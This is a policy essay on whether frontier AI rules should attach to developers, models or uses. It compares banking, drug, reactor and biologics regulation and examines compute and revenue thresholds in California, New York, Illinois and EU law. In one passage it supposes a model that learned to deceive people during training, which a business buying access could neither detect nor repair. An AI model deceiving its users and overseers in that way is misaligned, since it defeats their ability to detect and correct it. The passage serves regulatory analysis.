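# Regulating AI developers or AI models: what frontier AI oversight should attach to

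## Firm, product and use as objects of regulation

Frontier AI regulation governs the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. Its drafters have to decide whether the rules attach to the company, the model, or how people use the model.

Older fields of regulation offer two established patterns, judging the institution, as bank examiners do, or judging the product, as drug reviewers do. In the United States, examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) look at a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025) says they must have access to all of the bank's records and employees. *Step 4*, a guide for patients from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a team that studies all the data a company has submitted on one drug and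 its intended use, then approves or refuses the drug. A sound bank can generally offer a new kind of loan without showing it to an examiner first, but even the best-run drug company needs approval for each new drug.

AI law has borrowed from both patterns. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, counts three US states (California, New York and Illinois) and the European Union with statutes on the most capable models. A bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives would add a federal definition. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has now published a blueprint for a federal law.

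### Three kinds of rule

Firm-based regulation, often called "entity-based" in the literature, applies to a company based on features such as its size or spending, and governs its activities as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. They focus on the company because some serious failures have little to do with the properties of any one model. A developer might guard a valuable training algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body responsible for preventing such theft and sabotage.

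Model-based regulation applies when a particular model has certain features, and its duties concern that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

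Use-based regulation applies according to what people use an AI system for, regardless of who built it. Texas's HB 1709, which state legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and larger business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, loans, health care and the like. Supporters say this approach leaves developers free to experiment and deals with harm where it occurs. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that it spreads the burden very widely. On their reading of the Texas bill, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have owed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also doubt that users can deal with the gravest risks. If a model has learned to deceive people during training, a business that buys access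 to it has little chance of noticing and no way to repair it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the different regulatory treatment of banks and drugs to how their risks arise. A lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug does not normally become riskier because of something the company does after it leaves the factory. They place frontier AI in the same category as banks.

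### Trigger, examination and sanction

People who argue over firm-based and model-based rules often treat three separate decisions as one. A law needs a trigger, which is the test for whether it covers a company or model. It also needs an object of examination, which is what a regulator, an outside assessor or the company itself has to assess. Finally, it needs a sanction, which may fall on the company, as a fine does, or on the model, as a recall does. A legislature can choose the firm for some of these and the model for others.

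*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that advised the state, lists four possible bases for a regulatory trigger: the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the computation behind a model, the model itself (such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities), and the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users).

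California's current law, SB 53, regulates both firms and models. The state enacted it in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text. The Act covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. A company of that size must publish a safety policy that covers all its frontier models and deals with matters such as cybersecurity and internal governance. It must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model no later than deployment. The Act's sanctions apply only to the firm, which California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. No official gains the power under the Act to hold back or withdraw a model.

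The European Union's AI Act also starts from the model, but it gives the regulator powers over both the provider and the model. Article 51 places a general-purpose model in the strictest class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission.

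An argument about one of the three decisions does not necessarily settle the others. Critics of SB 1047 said that its threshold would cover more and more models as computing grew cheaper, and Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it would have missed small models with worrying abilities. If they are right, training computation is a poor trigger, but there may still be reason to test individual models once a company is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some requirements about models inside a regime for firms. They also accept, as a sensible intermediate step, a law that covers all of a company's risky activities once it trains a single large enough model.

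### How a developer makes and offers a model

The word "frontier" has caused some confusion. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, distinguished two meanings: the most advanced AI capabilities at a given time, and all models above a fixed level of risk, which over time come to include models far behind the best. They thought the first meaning was a more workable basis for regulation. In that sense, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day.

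*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how such a company works. The company first collects and cleans an immense number of examples, largely from the internet. In pretraining, it feeds these examples through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes a mistake. The numbers that record these strengths are the model's weights. Pretraining takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating this work, which is why theft of weights worries regulators. The Californian and European laws set their thresholds in training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

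In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They test it between rounds until it behaves as they want. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from this stage and from inference compute, the computation a finished model uses when it answers or acts. A "reasoning" model, for instance, works through intermediate steps before answering, so it uses more computation on each question.

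Developers turn models into products by adding other software. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions or other models to work with. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) uses the other common word, "harness". With a suitable scaffold, a model that could otherwise only answer questions becomes an agent that can browse the web, write and run programs, or buy things.

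A developer's staff often use a model before the public does. Outsiders know little about this internal deployment. A developer might have the model speed up its research or, in a case that Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine, trade on the financial markets. A law whose duties begin only at public release would not cover any of these uses.

Most leading developers also write two sorts of document about risk. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks across its models; Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A model report, often called a system card, describes the capabilities, risks and safeguards of one model. Under SB 53, a large developer's model report must summarise the risk assessments the company carried out under its framework.

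Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and offer access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Others publish open weights, which anyone can download. The comparison with banks fits hosted models much better, because a developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, tighten a filter or switch the service off, and its carelessness on any day can make the model more dangerous. Once people have copies of the weights, the developer's later conduct makes little difference to those copies. They are closer to a drug that has left the factory, except that the developer cannot recall them.

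Developers also keep changing a hosted model after release. They fine-tune it on new examples, connect it to databases of recent facts and alter the software around it, and none of this requires repeating pretraining. A model that an assessor tested in January may behave differently in June under the same name.

### Few firms, frequent releases, and capability outside the weights

Very few companies work at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten, and Sexton's list of frontier models in May 2026 has seven, each from a different developer, including Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. A regulator could get to know each of these companies well, which it could never do with every business that uses AI. But dangerous models may not remain limited to so few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier became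 able to help people make biological weapons, rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but might no longer be adequate. They offer no very good answer for what those rules would not cover. California's legislature included a similar warning in the findings of SB 53.

These companies also release models often. Five of the seven models on Sexton's list date from April 2026, while the FDA's reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a single drug. A regulator working at the FDA's pace would often reach its decision after the developer had a newer model ready. That favours ongoing examination of the company, though the public would not learn from it whether the latest model is safe.

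The remaining difficulty is that a model's abilities do not depend on its weights alone. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Such models also do better on many tasks when they get more time to think, with no change to their weights. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes nearly every major regulation then in force or in draft as relying on the belief that ever larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capability. That belief was too simple, although Bengio and colleagues find that using more compute in the initial training still improves models.

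Combining models makes it even harder to assess them one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent that lacks any secret data on biological threats, and the other is much weaker but has some of that data. Each might pass a test on its own. The danger comes from using them together, so an assessor would have to look at how the company runs its systems to find it.

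Regulating the company can also leave gaps, because other people can supply the scaffold. Sexton points out that agent systems such as OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw are not frontier models and fall outside rules written for models. A firm-based law could still reach Codex, because it comes from a large developer. But OpenClaw is open-source software that users can connect to a model of their choice, so a law aimed only at large developers could miss it too.

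## How bank supervision, drug approval and reactor licensing work

Bank supervision is the standard example of regulating firms, and drug approval of regulating products, but both regimes do a good deal of each. Bank supervisors approve some of the mathematical models that banks use, and drug regulators inspect factories. Nuclear regulation fits neither label well, because regulators license a design, a site and the company that will run the plant. Anyone who wants to copy one of these regimes for AI has to decide whether to copy its less familiar parts too.

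### Banks

A US bank needs a charter before it opens, either from a state or, for a national bank, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In *Regulating fintech*, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes entity-based regulation as a framework for firms that hold a specific licence or charter. A firm obtains the charter once and is then subject to rules that cover the whole firm.

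Examiners then return for as long as the bank exists. According to the OCC's *Examinations*, a national bank generally has a full on-site review every 12 to 18 months, in which examiners consider, among other things, how competent its managers and how sound its loans are. An older handbook, the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process*, allowed supervisors to change the date of the next examination if the bank's condition changed. Examiners express their findings as CAMELS ratings, named after the initials of the six areas they assess, which include capital and sensitivity to market risk. They rate each area, and the bank overall, from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest). A bank with a poor overall rating can expect closer supervision and limits on what it may do.

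Supervisors pay more attention to larger banks. The OCC's *Community Bank Supervision*, another older handbook, defined community banks as those with less than about $1 billion in assets. Under it, banks moved to a different supervisory process as they grew larger and more complex. The OCC has assigned examiners to work full time at the largest banks so that they can follow risks between formal reviews.

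Capital rules also tighten with size. A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer any. Regulators set the minimum as a share of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the international Basel standards require total capital of at least 8 percent, or $40 billion, before any buffers. If the bank is so large and connected that its failure would endanger the whole financial system, it must hold a further buffer of 1 to 3.5 percent, or $5 billion to $17.5 billion. It may therefore need more capital than another bank with identical loans.

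One kind of approval within this regime for firms looks more like drug review. The Basel standards let a bank calculate some of its risk weights with its own models, but only if its supervisor has approved them. A bank has a motive to build an optimistic model, because a lower estimate of risk saves it money. If the standard rules count a $10 billion loan portfolio in full, the 8 percent capital minimum is $800 million, whereas a model that counts the same loans at 60 percent reduces it to $480 million. The supervisor checks, for example, whether borrowers have defaulted about as often as the model predicted, and can withdraw permission later. The latest version of the standards also requires the modelled total across the whole bank to be at least 72.5 percent of the standard one.

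The comparison with a drug is limited because the bank does not sell these models, but the arrangement could be useful in an AI law. A developer that wanted to be excused from a general precaution because it had a particular monitoring system would first have to get that system approved, and a floor could limit how much the developer gained from the approval.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that consumer protection laws also regulate some financial products directly, alongside the supervision of the institutions that offer them.

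### Drugs

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and in animals, and then in people, usually in three phases. Small trials test safety and dose, somewhat larger ones look for signs that the drug works, and the largest compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company reports all the results to the FDA in an application that also covers the drug's composition, proposed label, and manufacturing methods and facilities.

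*FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, part of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out how the FDA handles a drug application. Staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. After the review, they send either an approval letter or a "complete response" letter, which explains what is preventing approval. The company may not market the drug before approval. To approve a drug, the FDA must find that it meets the legal standards for safety, effectiveness, manufacturing and labelling, but the agency has some discretion over the kind and amount of data it requires for a particular drug.

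The FDA approves a drug for stated uses. The statute, as a federal court quotes it in *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, requires the FDA to refuse a drug unless tests show that it is safe under the conditions "prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in the proposed label. The FDA may approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because the label restricts it to patients who would otherwise die, but it would not approve the same drug for headaches. An "FDA for AI" would be difficult to design because developers of general-purpose models do not normally propose a short list of uses, so reviewers would have no settled conditions under which to judge a model's safety. A law could require developers to declare specific uses, or it could define a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and have reviewers judge the model against those alone.

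The FDA also looks at where and how the company makes the drug. *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), the agency's current instructions for most human drugs, took effect on 10 August 2026. A team of reviewers first decides whether the factory needs a visit, based on its record, the complexity of the drug and the manufacturing process, and any doubt about the data in the application. Sometimes the team can rely on a trusted foreign regulator's report, records it requests from the factory, or a remote evaluation.

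If inspectors do go, they check whether the factory is ready for commercial production, whether its operations match the application, whether the application's data are genuine and complete, and whether the company is seriously committed to quality when it develops drugs. They audit the data on every visit. They examine the commitment to quality on the first visit, periodically after that, and whenever the quality system, management team or corporate structure has changed in a major way. A change of management can therefore lead to closer scrutiny even in a regime for approving products.

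After the visit, the FDA's assessor recommends either approving the application or withholding approval. A drug that did well in its trials can therefore be denied approval because of its factory. If inspectors find plant-wide problems, they can extend the inspection to drugs already on the market. The FDA also inspects factories when no application is pending. It once planned to visit each site every two years, but it now uses a risk model to choose sites for routine inspection.

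The data audit, in which a drug inspector can compare the application with the laboratory's original records, is perhaps the part of drug approval most worth copying for AI. Under SB 53, Californian developers publish reports on their own models, and readers cannot tell whether a company left out an unfavourable test.

### Reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used a two-step process to license nearly all of the plants now running. A company needed a construction permit to build the plant and then an operating licence to run it. In 1989 the NRC added the option of a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation.

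The 1989 process also lets applicants settle some questions in advance. A manufacturer can have a standard reactor design certified without naming a site, and a power company can obtain an early site permit without choosing a reactor and keep the permit for later use. An application for a combined licence may draw on a certified design, an early site permit, both or neither. If it uses both, reviewers can concentrate on whether the design suits the site and on the company that will run the reactor. The NRC must hold a public hearing before it issues a construction permit, an early site permit or a combined licence.

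A company that wants to operate a nuclear plant has to show that it has the technical ability and the money to do so. The people at the controls need individual licences. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors oversee the plant throughout its life. Ball and Ramakrishnan also cite strict safety protocols, security clearances for staff and intensive formal training. They place this kind of oversight at the most demanding end of what a firm-based AI law might require.

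Reactor licensing is a useful precedent where different companies control different parts of a system. One company may design a reactor that another runs, much as one developer may publish a model's weights that another business hosts. A regulator could assess the model once and reuse the result for each proposed deployment, while checking each host's security and staff separately. Reusing an assessment works for reactors because a certified design stays largely the same from one plant to the next. But an AI host can change the scaffold in an afternoon, and an assessment of the weights would then be a weaker guide to what the whole system can do.

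### The merger of two licences for biologics

The FDA has changed what it licenses at least once. Biologics are medicines that come from living sources or imitate them, such as vaccines, blood products and antibodies. Until the 1990s, a company generally needed two licences for each biologic, a product licence for the medicine and an establishment licence for the place where it was made. When a manufacturer contracted out significant manufacturing steps, each contractor's facility needed a licence too.

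The agency began to drop the second licence in *Elimination of Establishment License Application* (1996), a rule covering four categories of product, including therapeutic antibodies and drugs made with recombinant DNA. It explained that scientists could now describe these products much more rigorously, so reviewers could learn more from testing the finished product. It kept the establishment application for vaccines, because healthy people take them and safety is critical, and for blood products, because tests on the finished product might miss an infectious agent. For both, reviewers still wanted detailed information about the factory and its controls.

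The FDA had first proposed to cover any "well-characterized biotechnology product", and companies asked what that meant. After a workshop and public comment, the agency concluded that it might not be able to define the term clearly enough for applicants to know whether they qualified, so it listed the four categories by name. Drafters who want an AI law to apply to models with "dangerous capabilities" face much the same problem, and a list that an agency can update may be easier to apply than a general description.

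Congress then made a single biologics licence the rule for all these products in 1997, and the FDA implemented the change in *Biological Products Regulated Under Section 351 of the Public Health Service Act* (1999). A blood bank that changed how it irradiated four products at three locations previously had to file 12 licence supplements, but now it could file one with the data for every product and location.

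The single licence still depends partly on the factory, however. To grant it, the FDA must find that the product is "safe, pure, and potent" and that the facility meets standards designed to keep it so. Inspectors began checking on site, before approval, much of the information that reviewers had previously read in the establishment application. The FDA still has a separate programme for inspecting makers of biologics before it licenses their products.

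The 1996 rule is the more instructive of the two for AI because it tied the need for a separate factory review to how much a test of the finished product could reveal. If evaluators could reliably find every dangerous ability in a finished model, regulators would have less reason to examine how the developer trained it. As long as they cannot, AI models are more like blood than like a well-understood antibody, and there is a good case for examining the developer's processes as well.

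### The FDA's attempt to vet software companies

In 2017 the FDA tried shifting some of its oversight from the product to the firm. Some software, such as an app that helps diagnose a disease, counts as a medical device in its own right. Its makers update it often, but US law on medical devices dates from 1976 and rests on fixed classes of device. The agency's Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, explored whether officials could assess a company's general quality and then ask for less evidence about each of its products.

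The FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* outlines how Pre-Cert was designed to work. The FDA would first conduct an "excellence appraisal" of the company. It would then decide whether a particular product needed review before sale and, if so, carry out a shortened review. Once the product was in use, data on its performance would show whether it was still safe and effective.

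RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA chose nine companies from 103 applicants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Google's Verily. *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health Pre-Cert Program* (Mezher, 2018) says FDA staff visited each company for two days. The agency chose only nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get clearance from the White House budget office before putting identical questions to ten or more people or companies.

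The FDA published its conclusions in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). The appraisals covered 12 subjects, including leadership, risk management, testing and the control of outside suppliers. Staff collected 250 measures that companies might use to track their own performance and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). They found that following such measures over time was more informative than reading a company's written procedures. This finding is relevant to AI laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks, which are also written procedures.

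The agency also tested whether an appraisal could replace part of a normal product review. Staff took applications they had already decided and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the appraisal. They concluded that reviewers needed either a bare statement that the company had passed or a detailed account of the whole appraisal. Medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially among reviewers who had not seen an appraisal.

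For new products, the FDA planned to compare a mock application under the Pre-Cert approach with the real one, which would go through ordinary review. But the law allowed the agency to use the approach formally only for "De Novo" applications, a route for new kinds of device, and with nine companies in the pilot there were few of those. A De Novo decision also sets conditions for later devices that are substantially equivalent, whoever makes them, so conditions written for a company that had passed an appraisal would have applied to competitors that had never had one. The agency also could not demand information that existing law did not already require. The companies volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.

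The FDA concluded that it could not practically run the Pre-Cert programme under its existing powers and that Congress would have to change the law. At least one expert had warned of this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. The agency suggested that any new powers should supplement the established routes to market.

Missing legal authority explains only some of the pilot's difficulties. Staff had begun the appraisals without fixed criteria to avoid constraining the design too early, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The FDA also found that appraising the company could not replace reviewing each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it said it needed to do more work to identify those for which a company appraisal would be enough.

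So few products went through the FDA's pilot that it provides little evidence on whether good companies reliably make safe software. It is more useful as a guide to dividing the work of review. The FDA thought that one appraisal of a company's development processes could cover many products, so reviewers could concentrate on what was specific to each device. An AI regulator could similarly examine a developer's security and testing practices once a year and limit the review of each model to what that model can do. To avoid depending on volunteers, as the FDA had to, the regulator would need the legal power to demand information about the company from the start.

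### When rules should follow the firm and when the activity

Financial regulators have argued for years about a similar choice, and some have tried to state a general rule. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022), written at the BIS, addresses threats to financial stability and classifies rules by what they constrain. An activity-based rule restricts one activity, regardless of what else the firm does. An entity-based rule restricts a combination of activities within one firm.

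A limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house is activity-based. If the limit is 80 percent, a buyer of a $400,000 house can borrow at most $320,000, regardless of the lender's finances. A minimum capital requirement is entity-based, because it depends on both what the bank lends and how it funds itself.

This classification doesn't specify who has to obey the rule. Borio and colleagues note that a mortgage limit may in practice apply only to banks. Such a limit is still activity-based in their sense, but other lenders can escape it. In the terms used earlier for AI laws, the trigger is the firm and the object of examination is the activity.

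International Monetary Fund staff (2014) diagrammed the gaps that each approach leaves. When a rule covers only one type of firm, regulators lose sight of an activity that moves to another type, and when it covers only one activity, they miss what happens when firms take up a different one. In AI, a law for large developers would not cover a small company that took up a dangerous kind of training, while a law about public release would not cover a large developer's internal use of the same model.

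For Borio and colleagues, the choice between activity-based and entity-based rules depends on the source of the danger. Activity-based rules are better when the failure of an activity could destabilise the system even if the firms that perform it survive, and when regulators can control the activity without reference to the rest of the firm. Entity-based rules are better when the danger comes from the failure of firms that combine activities. Banks are the clearest example. They are vulnerable because they borrow for short periods, lend for long ones and fund themselves mostly with other people's money. Neither taking deposits nor making long loans creates that weakness alone. Regulators can also use both kinds of rule together, as they do with mortgage limits and capital requirements.

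An AI developer can create similar combinations. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, a company has a capable agent and a weaker model with secret biological data, and the danger appears only when it uses the two together. Another example is a very capable model combined with poor security. Publishing a model's weights is closer to a single activity. Its risk depends mostly on what other people can do with the model, and a rule could require the same test of everyone who wants to publish a model of that kind.

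Borio and colleagues also consider large technology companies that have moved into finance. A payments service may be a small part of such a company's business and still handle a large share of a country's payments. They would begin with rules for the activity and add entity-based rules, because the failure of a company that provides so many services could seriously damage the whole financial system. The company might have to put its financial business into separate subsidiaries so that financial regulation doesn't cover everything it does. A firm-based AI law raises the same question of how much to cover at a company like Google, which trains frontier models but also sells advertising and makes phones. A separate AI subsidiary would give the law a clearer boundary, though regulators would still have to watch the parent if it supplied the computers, the security and many of the users.

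Some writers on financial regulation reject the common view that rules for an activity must treat all competitors alike. They argue that if the aim is to protect the whole financial system, a firm that handles half of a country's payments should meet a stricter standard than one that handles a hundredth. This partly answers the complaint that firm-based AI rules would treat similar models differently depending on who built them. The argument is convincing for harms that grow with the number of people and businesses that rely on a model, such as a widespread outage. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a small company's model could help an attacker just as much as a large company's.

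### Whether a drug can become riskier after approval

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for treating AI developers like banks. Their argument depends partly on the claim that a bank's actions can suddenly make its product riskier, whereas a drug company's actions cannot, "under most circumstances", do the same to a drug it has already shipped.

When the FDA approves a drug, the company may go on making it for decades, so the drug's safety continues to depend on the company. If the company neglects its cleaning or accepts a contaminated ingredient, the next batch can be dangerous under the same approval. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), lets the government withdraw a drug's approval if new information shows that the manufacturing methods or facilities are inadequate. The FDA also carries out routine inspections to guard against such failures. The company's later conduct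 matters less for pills already in a pharmacy, but the company can still make them more dangerous in practice by promoting them for a use that the FDA never reviewed, or by delaying a recall after it learns of a defect.

Whether a bank's later troubles affect a customer also depends on the product. Depositors rely on the bank being able to repay them every day, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed in 2023. With a fixed-rate mortgage, the borrower already has the money, and the bank's later troubles do not raise the interest rate. Any ruinous terms were in the contract when the borrower signed it.

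The contrast between the two industries is therefore less sharp than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. They are still right that the more a product's safety depends on what the company does after the sale, the stronger the case for continuing to supervise the company. The safety of a model that the developer hosts and keeps updating depends heavily on the developer, and each update resembles a new batch from the factory. That is a good reason to inspect the developer in addition to testing the model, just as drug regulators inspect the factory and also require evidence about every new drug.

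Ball and Ramakrishnan also observe that legislators in the United States have often chosen firm-based rules where products change quickly and differ widely across an industry, as in finance and insurance. Drug development is slow and its methods change little from year to year, so a regulator can keep using the same form of review. Detailed requirements for testing one generation of AI models might not suit the next.

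## Deciding which developers are covered

To write a trigger, drafters choose something to measure, such as training compute or annual revenue, and set a threshold for it. They also have to say whose activity counts and over what period. If they use two measures, whether they join them with "and" or "or" can affect coverage more than either threshold does.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares two versions of California's SB 1047. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if people could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test brought in small but capable models. The final bill dropped that test and covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at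 cloud-computing prices, so it left out large models that had become cheap to train. A separate clause covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

The cost test would have raised the effective compute threshold as computing became cheaper, without anyone amending the bill. Suppose computing costs $1 for every 10^18 operations, so that a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, a run has to use 2 × 10^26 operations to cost that much. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure.

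### Thresholds in current laws and proposals

California, New York and Illinois now define covered developers in almost the same way, based on two thresholds in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. That revenue can come from any business, including one unrelated to AI. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million and also covered some models below the compute threshold.

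New York began with a different test. The first draft of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the State Senate, covered models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version the governor signed in December 2025 applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models.

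In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that replaced this spending test with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's two thresholds and has no clause on distilled models. It exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes its thresholds as "materially identical" to those of the other two states. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

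The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, but crossing it only creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", which the provider can contest (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation as posing such risk (European Commission, 2025). The EU test has no minimum revenue, so it can apply to a very small company.

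Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative $1 billion trigger is based on a developer's research spending, not on its models, and applies to either the previous calendar year's spending or the spending planned for the current one.

Two proposals from 2026 combine a compute threshold with a financial one. Anthropic (2026), which would be subject to its own proposal, suggested in June that a federal law cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company had earlier mentioned a revenue figure of about $100 million in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August, would cover a developer that has trained or begun to train a model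 with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

### The case against training compute

Critics of compute thresholds often cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. A threshold high enough to exclude ordinary models may therefore also exclude a small model that is as capable as the best models from a few months earlier.

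This problem is more serious for a law that covers individual models than for one that covers companies. A developer that makes an excellent small model has often trained a larger one too, which can bring the company within the law. But some duties may still not apply to the small model. SB 53, for example, requires model reports only for frontier models, which excludes a small model trained from scratch with fewer than 10^26 operations. New York's original clause on distilled models would have closed part of this gap.

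It is also not obvious which operations to count. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, most people assumed that pretraining took about 99 percent of the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan report later estimates that post-training takes 10 to 20 percent. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original run. It does not specify whether to count the computation that other models use to generate synthetic training data.

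That omission could decide whether a company is covered. A developer might use 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 10^25 to generate synthetic data. The total is 9.5 × 10^25 without the synthetic data, just below the threshold, and 1.05 × 10^26 with it, just above. A similar question about what to count comes up when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, or when an experimental technique uses a lot of computation and achieves nothing.

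Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some of these questions to become harder. If a model keeps learning from its work after release, everything it does might have to count as training, and nearly every popular model would eventually cross the threshold. A company might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor with much less computation. They fear that states will answer such questions differently, that companies will keep their totals just below the threshold, and that regulators will waste scarce staff on checking the calculations. The amended RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could therefore settle some of the questions for New York, but California and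 Illinois would not have to follow it.

Compute thresholds also go out of date, and can end up covering too many models or missing dangerous ones. SB 1047's critics warned that cheaper computing would bring in more and more models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU is closer to this problem because its threshold is lower, at 10^25. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so dangerous models may appear below the threshold. Bullock and colleagues attribute both problems to compute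 being only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a rough guide to its risk.

### The case for training compute

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can tell whether it will be covered before it has built anything. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data for each weight the model uses. A model with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 operations. The developer has to settle these figures early because it must reserve the chips.

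EU law requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the notice may be due before training has finished. A regulator that relied on test results to learn about a model would find out much later.

Compute also compares well with other technical measures. Bullock and colleagues note that it is more closely linked to performance than the number of weights or the size of the training data, and that it is hard to manipulate. The counting problems Ball and Ramakrishnan raise matter mainly for developers near the threshold. A company that has used 5 × 10^26 operations, for example, is above a threshold of 10^26 however anyone treats its synthetic data.

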